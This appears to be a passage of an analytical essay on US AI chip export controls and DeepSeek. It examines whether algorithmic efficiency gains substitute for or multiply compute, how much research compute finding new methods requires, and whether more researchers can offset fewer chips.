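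Even if the cost curve is right, being ahead on it may not be worth so much. Amodei himself estimated that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind, which is close enough for many uses. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview with his colleague Sam Winter-Levy that the US and China might be racing to build the most powerful model or to build cheap, useful ones that people around the world adopt, and that in January 2025 it was unclear which race would matter more (Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*). Copying could also erode the lead. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, lists protection from free-riding among the assumptions on which American policy depends.

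Amodei also has an interest, since weaker Chinese rivals would benefit Anthropic, though he denied that the controls were a way to avoid competition. Anyone can check his argument about spending against the budgets, so it doesn't depend on trusting him. The lasting lead is speculation, and he presented it only as a possibility.

### "The controls had barely begun to bite"

This argument starts with a mistake in the first rule. The October 2022 limits covered a chip only if it exceeded both a processing threshold and a threshold for the speed of its links to other chips. CSIS reports that officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a compliant chip, leaving Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, in the meantime. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links without changing their processing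 speed, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 followed after a light redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the twelve months between the first rule and the ban exceeded $9 billion, although this includes some chips that had little to do with AI.

In January 2025, Heim and Huang, two researchers who wrote about DeepSeek for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thought it was premature to call the controls a failure. Companies keep AI chips for years, and Chinese companies were still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the real test of the controls to come when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand their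 data centres.

According to a RAND article co-written by Lennart Heim, who works there, an earlier ban would have forced DeepSeek to use H20s, which do 6.7 times less computation than the H100. On the same number of chips, pretraining V3 would have taken about a year instead of 54 days.

Heim and Huang expected shortages to affect single training runs less than serving users, which they said typically takes 60 to 80 per cent of an AI company's compute. An early hint of this came when DeepSeek's app became popular and the company had outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of chips was far more likely.

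If the controls had not yet limited DeepSeek's access to chips, they can't have forced it to become efficient, so this argument and the one from scarcity can't both be wholly right. Amodei's position was consistent because he thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American laboratories. CSIS attributed DeepSeek's success to the delay and its difficulties to the controls. Both claims can be true only if DeepSeek had enough chips to train V3 but too few to grow.

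The problem with the "not yet" argument is that supporters can repeat it after every disappointment, by pointing to another loophole or saying that the real controls will start with the next rule. Delay also gives China time to stockpile. Reports of the plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, five months before the rule, and RAND thinks China probably stockpiled enough to keep making its own AI chips for a while. At least some officials did give a rough date. According to Rhodium Group, BIS expected the effect of the controls to become clearer as Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100's generation, spread through data centres outside China, where it would dominate by 2026.

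### "Controls buy time"

Heim and Huang thought the controls could delay China's access to AI capabilities but not prevent it for good. As methods improve, more companies can reach any given level of capability, so they wanted governments to use the delay to build defences against harmful uses of AI. They also argued that a chip shortage hinders uses that need a great deal of compute, like mass surveillance, but does little to stop those that a single person can carry out with one copy of a model.

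Winter-Levy similarly distinguished two theories of the controls. He argued that DeepSeek had cast doubt on the optimistic theory that the controls could stop China from training any highly capable model, but had not weakened the more realistic theory that they could slow the spread of AI through China's economy and army. Serving billions of people takes far more chips than training one impressive model. He expected neither country to get a lasting monopoly. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which wanted much tighter controls, thought that models as good as the best of 2024 would spread everywhere by default.

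This argument is the easiest to defend, partly because any delay counts as a success. Neither Heim and Huang nor the Carnegie pair said how many months they expected. A critic like ITIF can fairly ask whether an unspecified delay is worth the lost sales, and it probably isn't if nobody builds the defences in the meantime. Amodei would object that the argument undervalues delay, since he thinks a short lead at the right moment could be decisive.

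### What can Liang's words prove?

Defenders of the controls, including CSIS, RAND, Heim and Huang, and the Foundation for American Innovation, cited a July 2024 interview with Liang. In the interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, he said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

Liang also said that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power to get the same results. He estimated that the best Chinese model designs and training techniques needed twice the compute of the best foreign ones, and that poorer use of data doubled it again. CSIS misread the fourfold figure as a penalty for using the H800 instead of the H100, and Heim and Huang misread it as a measure of DeepSeek's shortage of compute. The gap in methods that Liang described makes a chip shortage hurt more, but the embargo didn't create it and better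 research could close it. V3, released five months after Liang spoke, suggests that DeepSeek closed a good part of it.

In the same interview Liang said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people, so even in 2024 chips weren't his only explanation. He was also answering a question about fundraising as the head of a company funded by a rich hedge fund, and someone in that position has a reason to blame an embargo rather than his own engineers.

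However, Liang's complaint gave Washington a reason to keep the controls, which was not what he wanted. Xu Bing, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, also called computing power the biggest gap with the United States and put it at roughly tenfold, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Liang and Xu both buy chips. The head of the cloud business at Huawei, which sells an alternative to advanced chips, took the opposite view, that China can lead in AI without them (Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud*).

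In a leaked talk of May 2026, Liang told investors that every difference between Chinese and American AI came down to computing resources. But he also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent all 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) of its new funding, so money had become a problem after all. A founder raising funds has reason to stress the cost of compute, but Liang doesn't seem to have meant the remarks for the public. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he paused the next funding round in frustration when they spread. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but institutions that invested in the company told 李 and 温 that it was genuine.

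Liang's statements are decent evidence that a lack of chips limited what DeepSeek could attempt, but they don't show how much of that lack was due to the controls and how much to the price of chips.

### What each argument predicts

The arguments of early 2025 can be turned into predictions. Several of these are about the capability lag, the time a follower takes to reach a level the frontier has already reached.

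| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity breeds efficiency | Chinese developers close the capability lag with much less compute than Americans use | American developers prove just as efficient, and the lag grows as the gap in chips grows |
| Lost sales feed Huawei | Huawei replaces Nvidia in China, then competes with it abroad | Chinese developers keep seeking Nvidia chips, and Huawei can't make enough of its own |
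| Savings go into larger models | Spending at the frontier keeps rising, and the best models of 2026 and 2027 take millions of chips | Spending falls, or somebody matches the best models of the day with a small fraction of the compute |
| The controls take years to bite | The lag grows in 2026, as Blackwell chips come to dominate outside China | The lag holds steady or shrinks while China falls further behind in chips |
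| The controls only buy time | Models as good as the best of 2024 spread everywhere, while Chinese companies struggle to serve large numbers of users | Those capabilities stay scarce, or Chinese services grow without trouble |

The capability lag in 2026 is the most useful of these tests because the arguments from scarcity and delay imply opposite outcomes, but either outcome could have another explanation. If the lag didn't grow, the reason might only be that Chinese developers kept getting chips, since the US government let Nvidia sell the H20 again in 2025 and opened the way to H200 sales in 2026, and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. If the lag grew, American companies might simply have outspent Chinese ones. Telling these explanations apart from the effects of the controls requires knowing how many chips Chinese developers had and how many more they would have bought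 if the law had let them.

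## Does better efficiency replace compute or multiply it?

Both sides of the dispute over DeepSeek agreed that training methods were improving quickly. Brookings argued that better methods could make up for missing chips, while Amodei argued that they made every chip more useful, so the developer with the most chips gained the most. Deciding between these views requires knowing how much a new method helps at different sizes of training run, and researchers have little direct evidence on that.

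### Effective compute

Researchers often combine methods and chips in one number, effective compute:

E = A × C,

where C is training compute in FLOP and A is algorithmic efficiency, measured against some older method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea. If a new method gets the same results with a third of the operations, A is 3, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is worth 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the old kind. Better training text counts towards A, as do better model designs.

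The factor for a single improvement is called its compute-equivalent gain. Researchers calculate it by taking an old-style model and a new-style model that perform equally well and dividing the old one's compute by the new one's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek's V3 in this way. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours and V3 took 2.788 million, a gain of about 11. This figure is rough because the two companies used different chips, but counting operations per token gives a similar gain of just under ten.

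The formula assumes that A is the same for small and huge training runs. If it is, a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. If A grows or shrinks with the size of the run, a new method also changes who is ahead and by how much.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from money. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, and b operations produce a model with performance p:

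b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

f_h describes how many operations a sum of money buys, and f_a describes the performance current methods get from those operations. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a, so the same money buys better performance every year.

A developer needs E*/A operations to reach a capability that requires effective compute E*, where A is algorithmic efficiency. If A rises tenfold, the number of operations falls to a tenth, and some developers who previously couldn't afford the capability now can. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Their example is a program that sorts images with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

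Meanwhile, a developer that spends as much as before has ten times the effective compute and can train a better model. This is the performance effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as its 2020 model GPT-3, but Epoch AI notes that it does much better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

Every improvement in efficiency both reduces the compute needed for a given capability and increases what a given amount of compute can achieve. If everyone has the same methods, the biggest spenders reach a new capability first, medium-sized companies reach it later and individuals last, by which time the biggest spenders have moved on. A shortage of compute therefore delays a capability without preventing it. Heim made the same argument about China in January 2025.

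Pilz and colleagues also discuss factors that could change this picture, such as a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method does little for the leader and mainly helps others catch up. General-purpose models were still improving quickly in 2026, but some uses that worry governments may have low ceilings. For example, a censor's filter that already catches most forbidden phrases gains little from a better model.

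Training data could also run short, which would reduce the advantage of having more compute. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026. Developers have since started training partly on text written by models, but nobody outside the companies knows how well that works at the largest scale.

Finally, developers may not have equal access to methods. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. A developer that lacks a method can't use it to replace or multiply compute until it rediscovers the method or hires someone who knows it. Secrecy has mostly favoured the companies with the most compute, because they can afford the largest research teams. A secret method could in principle help a developer with few chips catch up, but DeepSeek published its main techniques.

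### Two developers, one with ten times the compute

In this example, a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵. The table lists effective compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP used with the old method.

| New method | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Tenfold gain for both | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 30-fold gain at large scale, 8-fold at small scale | 300 | 8 | 37.5 |
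| 8-fold gain at large scale, 30-fold at small scale | 80 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 8-fold gain at large scale, 80-fold at small scale | 80 | 80 | 1 |

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, a uniform tenfold efficiency gain brings the follower to the leader's previous level but leaves the leader still ten times ahead. If the gain is 30-fold at large scale and 8-fold at small scale, the follower's effective compute rises eightfold, but it falls much further behind the leader. The follower catches up only if the new method helps it ten times as much as it helps the leader. If both have access to the same methods, the follower can't overtake the leader, because the leader could always copy the follower's smaller run.

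The models differ less than these ratios suggest. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, a tenfold lead in effective compute makes the leader's error about 11 per cent lower than the follower's, and a 37.5-fold lead makes it 17 per cent lower.

A tenfold lead in compute can also be a short lead in time. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and both developers' compute grows fourfold, which is close to the historical trend for notable models. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the follower reaches the leader's present level in about 11 months. If the follower's compute stops growing, only its methods improve, and it takes just over two years to reach that level. Its lag then grows by nearly seven months for every year its compute doesn't grow. Controls that only keep the ratio at ten would therefore leave China less than a year behind, while controls that stopped its compute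 from growing would have a much larger effect over time.

### How the gain changes with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether efficiency gains depend on compute. The researchers tried to account for an earlier estimate that the efficiency of training language models had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

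They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it contributed. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed one part at a time, such as the rule that adjusts the parameters or the way the model records word order. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of error. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

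Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better training text and better ways of splitting text into tokens, which were hard to test at this size. These brought the explained gain to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. To reach one fairly high level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves were

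LSTM: error above the floor ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: error above the floor ∝ C^(−0.093),

where the floor is the error that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one. Those later improvements shifted the curve a little, while the switch from LSTMs made it steeper.

The Transformer's steeper curve helps developers with more compute. If one developer trains with ten times as much compute as another, its error above the floor is 14 per cent lower when both use LSTMs and 19 per cent lower when both use Transformers. With LSTMs, it would need about 24 times as much compute as the other developer to get the same 19 per cent reduction, since 10 raised to the power 0.093/0.067 is roughly 24.

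The other change that mattered more at large scale corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling research implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla work in 2022 showed that the model and the text should grow about equally. The two recipes gave similar results for small models, so the mistake wasted little compute, but it wasted more as training runs grew.

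Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88 per cent of the total when measured by logarithms, which is the fair way to divide credit among gains that multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the old trend for chips, would give over ten years.

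Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point with doubling times. It finds that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of growing compute, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold over the same period, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the one-time replacement of LSTMs. The paper uses figures that differ somewhat from those in the current version of the MIT paper.

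If this is right, export controls limit both a developer's access to chips and how much it gains from other people's discoveries.

### How far to trust these numbers

The models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, while V3 has 671 billion. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 10²² FLOP is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Training V3 took about 250 times more compute than 10²² FLOP.

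Over such a distance, small inaccuracies in the slopes greatly change the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, up or down, while holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the difference between the exponents, since researchers have put far more effort into learning to scale Transformers.

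The result also depends on which method is used as the baseline. Measured against LSTMs, mixture-of-experts Transformers seem to gain about 63 per cent a year in efficiency, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with the size of the training run. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. No developer today would use an LSTM, so the comparison with recent methods matters more for the competition between the US and China. In the MIT experiments, the gains over recent methods hardly depended on scale.

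However, Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixtures of experts rather than testing them. Forethought cites two later studies that found much larger gains over dense models, sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ in the other. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. DeepSeek, which was short of chips, made the technique famous and saved more operations with it than with any other, but developers with more chips probably gain more from it.

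Better data may work the other way. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models with each year's best-known public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, while newer model designs cut it by only 3.7. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data.

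Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. A method that helps most when compute is scarce narrows the gap between developers with less compute and those with more. Patel and Han also think their result understates the value of better model designs, which did more to keep very large training runs from breaking down than to save operations. That kind of progress helps only developers with enough chips for such runs.

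### The 22,000-fold estimate

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) produced the estimate that the MIT group set out to explain. They collected the published error, size and training text of hundreds of language models, and fitted a curve in which efficiency grows at a steady rate. They found that efficiency improved 2.83-fold a year, which halves the compute needed about every eight months. This became the standard figure, and much of the belief that efficiency gains will soon outweigh hardware controls rests on it.

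Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) explains how the method can mislead. If everyone had switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the advantage over LSTMs would have grown each year as the runs grew. A fitted curve would have shown steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had improved an algorithm after the switch. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, but admits having no experience training language models.

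Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the curve treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. But companies choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the best companies also use the most data, the curve attributes the effect of their skill to the data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if good methods let companies use less data.

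Whitfill found a hint that Ho overestimated how fast efficiency improves. In experiments that hold the method fixed, error falls as training data grows, with an exponent of about 0.37, but Ho's curve had an exponent of 0.04. Since the calculation divides by this exponent, Ho's rate of progress could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, efficiency would improve by about 12 per cent a year instead of nearly tripling. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

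Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's later essay, accepts that Whitfill's criticism could be devastating. But he has raised his own best guess to about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. The new figure includes later training stages such as reinforcement learning, which the 2024 estimate left out. He also points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which he also worked on, estimates efficiency from test scores instead of prediction error, but its range is similarly wide and it had too few models to check whether the gains depended on scale.

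The 22,000-fold figure is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of what developers achieved as their compute grew, but a poor forecast for a developer whose compute has stopped growing. It is unclear how poor, because the strongest evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale comes from a switch that everyone made years ago.

### Would developers with less compute find different methods?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple models of progress. In the usual one, capability equals A × C, so better methods can always make up for a lack of compute. In the other, which they describe as an extreme case, capability equals

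min(A, C) × C.

Better methods then help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A exceeds C, capability stays at C² no matter how much the methods improve. Under a strict chip limit, better methods can raise capability indefinitely in the first model, but only until A reaches C in the second.

Cunningham and colleagues think the MIT results conclusively rule out the first model. That seems too strong given how far Gundlach's group had to extrapolate. Cunningham's group also offers another explanation for the results, that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. A researcher whose employer will have ten times more chips in two years has little reason to perfect a method for small runs. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.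 Economists call this directed technical change.

Some evidence supports this. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, according to Epoch AI. A frontier company drops such ideas, but a company that can't do large runs could still use them. The data-filtering results are an example. Sanderson and colleagues got up to a 3.5-fold gain on small models by combining techniques that help at any scale, while techniques suited to large scale made those models worse. They conclude that restricting hardware can slow progress but can't prevent all of it.

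On the other hand, university researchers have been short of compute for years, and some of them work on small models. They have found useful improvements, but nothing that lets a small model match the frontier. Ho similarly asks why nobody has found such methods if they are easy to find. This isn't decisive, because universities also lack the money and engineers of a company like DeepSeek. Chinese developers under export controls have both, so they are a better test. So far, their best-known response to scarce compute is V3's mixture of experts, which seems to work better the more compute a developer has.

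### What would make efficiency a real substitute

For a fixed capability, efficiency already replaces compute. That is the access effect, and it is a problem for any policy that tries to keep a particular capability out of reach. Replacing compute in the race for the best model is much harder. If the gain from a new method is proportional to C^s, then a leader with R times the follower's compute has

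R^(1+s)

times its effective compute. With s = 0 the gain is uniform and the lead stays at R. For the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, s was about 0.39, so the lead grew. Methods with a negative s, as data filtering may be, shrink the lead. The lead disappears only at s = −1, where a developer with a tenth of the compute gets ten times the benefit.

At that point A × C is the same for everyone, so the leader gains nothing from its additional chips. To replace compute, a method would have to make it impossible to train a better model by using more chips, not just reduce the cost of training. This could happen if models reached a ceiling, or if good data ran out and more compute couldn't produce more of it. The evidence would be large training runs that use the new method and produce models no better than those from small runs. V3 didn't provide this evidence, because DeepSeek trained it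 at only one scale and American companies could apply the same techniques with far more chips.

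## Does finding better algorithms itself take large compute?

Critics of the chip controls expect better methods to make up for missing chips. Whether they can depends partly on how much compute researchers need to find those methods. Effective compute is E = A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is compute, and chip controls lower C. If a small team with a few dozen chips can keep raising A, methods will keep improving in a country under embargo. If researchers need large clusters to find and test new methods, the controls also slow the growth of A, which delays the gains the critics expect.

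### Where research compute goes

A developer's research and development (R&D) compute includes the final training runs for the models it releases. It also covers trial runs of new designs, tests at increasing sizes, training text generated with existing models, and models it never releases. Most of this is experiment compute in a loose sense.

Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending went to final training runs. Press reports of the company's finances suggested a total of about $5 billion. Epoch then estimated the cost of each final run, assuming, for example, that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The final runs came to only about a tenth of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish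 their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentage shares.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
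| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs, but 41 times as much on everything else. For Z.ai, the ratios are 18 and 24. Comparisons of finished models therefore understate how far the Chinese companies lag in research compute.

These estimates are rough. They measure spending, not computing operations, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the split in operations is probably less lopsided. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to 12.2 per cent without the Hailuo models. Total spending has also grown since these estimates. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but nobody outside the company knows how it divides that sum.

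### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Large research budgets don't prove that research needs them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced the innovation and, where possible, records the speed of the hardware.

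Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations took almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to check that the results stayed the same. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time, because engineers can't use eight chips to test a way of spreading work over thousands.

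Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict compute limit. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for it. This conclusion is more credible because Barnett would like compute limits to work.

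The catalogue contains five of DeepSeek's own contributions, including its mixture-of-experts design and its compressed store for attention. The experiments for these five used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 could have run them all in nine days at the speed they reached during that training.

However, the half of the innovations in the catalogue that needed little compute are mostly the older ones. Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Eight of the 36 innovations date from 2024, and the GPT-2 limit would have ruled out all eight. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a month on about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that limits at that level might slow progress. A thousand H100s is half the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3, but more than the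 760 above which the November 2026 rule on rented chips applies.

The bigger problem is that Barnett counted only published successes. Papers rarely mention failed experiments, and the catalogue leaves out most later tests of whether an idea still helps in a larger model. DeepSeek's five innovations took about a sixth as much compute as V3's pretraining. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent between 3 and 9 times as much on everything else as on final runs. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since those three companies' budgets also cover later training stages and generating data, but the large difference suggests that successful experiments account for a small part of what a developer spends to find them.

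Testing at scale accounts for some of the rest. The catalogue lists 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for an early paper on training with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's trial of 8-bit training used at least that much, although other researchers had already published the basic idea. Some gains are also barely visible in small models. One example is the Chinchilla correction, which took about 10²³ FLOP to establish, roughly 2,600 times as much as the experiments in the Transformer paper.

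The Transformer is evidence for both sides. Its inventors found it on a single machine, but its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run, so their experiments could not have shown how valuable it would become. A team with few chips can come up with new ideas but can't easily tell which of them will still work in a model a thousand times larger. A company wants to know that before committing its whole cluster for two months.

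### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A developer short of chips could hire more people to design its experiments carefully and discard bad ideas before testing them. Economists describe how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs increases its compute per researcher by σ per cent. The usual formula for research effort F, with research compute K and research labour L, is

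F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits the result.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and K, L and F all start at 1, and an export control then cuts research compute by 90%.

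| σ | Research effort with the same staff | Research effort with ten times the staff | Staff needed to restore it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | No number is enough |
| Close to 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No number is enough |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 2.58, a country with plenty of engineers could make up for the lost compute by hiring, but if it is 0.5, even unlimited hiring would restore research effort to only a fifth of its former level.

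The estimate σ = 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which examines how AI companies changed their mix of inputs as prices changed. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of each company's staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices. Over the decade, computing operations became far cheaper relative to researchers' time, and the companies increased their compute per researcher so much that compute's share of spending rose. The estimate of 2.58 reflects this shift, which is what companies do when they can replace one input with the other.

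Their second version of the calculation replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best models:

number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute.

Here x is how many times smaller than a full-size run an experiment can be and still reliably predict the result, so if a run a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000. As models grew, each near-frontier experiment needed more compute, and its price rose faster than wages even though each operation became cheaper. The companies still shifted their spending towards compute as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably can't replace it with more researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of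 zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the two versions count inputs differently. The first assumes that a researcher in 2024 gets as much from a given number of operations as a researcher in 2014 did, while the second assumes that those operations lose value as the frontier moves on. The second assumption seems closer to how developers work, but the evidence for its result is weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Denain and Wu's later figures (Wu worked on both papers) put research spending at several times the cost of final runs,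 not a third.

The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, it fell to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. In the example above, the developer would then need about 24 times as many researchers, rather than 2.5 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could randomly vary how much staff and compute its teams get and compare the results or, more easily, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

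OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly moved other models' experiments onto the free chips, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. This shows that even at one of the best-supplied companies in the world, researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, but it doesn't show how much they learned from the extra compute.

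### How ideas spread

A developer that copies a method doesn't have to repeat the search for it. Ideas spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and sometimes a developer only needs to know that something is possible. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Part of what these followers saved was the work of finding out whether the approach worked.

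If copying were easy enough, followers would need few experiments and could put most of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax put 22.6 per cent into final runs, which may be a sign of this, but Z.ai put in 12.3 per cent, close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle this. Both Chinese companies still spent far more on searching and testing than on final runs.

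Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that copying also helps the leaders. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and inspect its published models, and researchers move in both directions between poorer and richer laboratories. Starting salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for living costs. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Epoch AI doubted that copied methods could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Training on a rival's outputs, which is different from copying its methods, helps the follower more.

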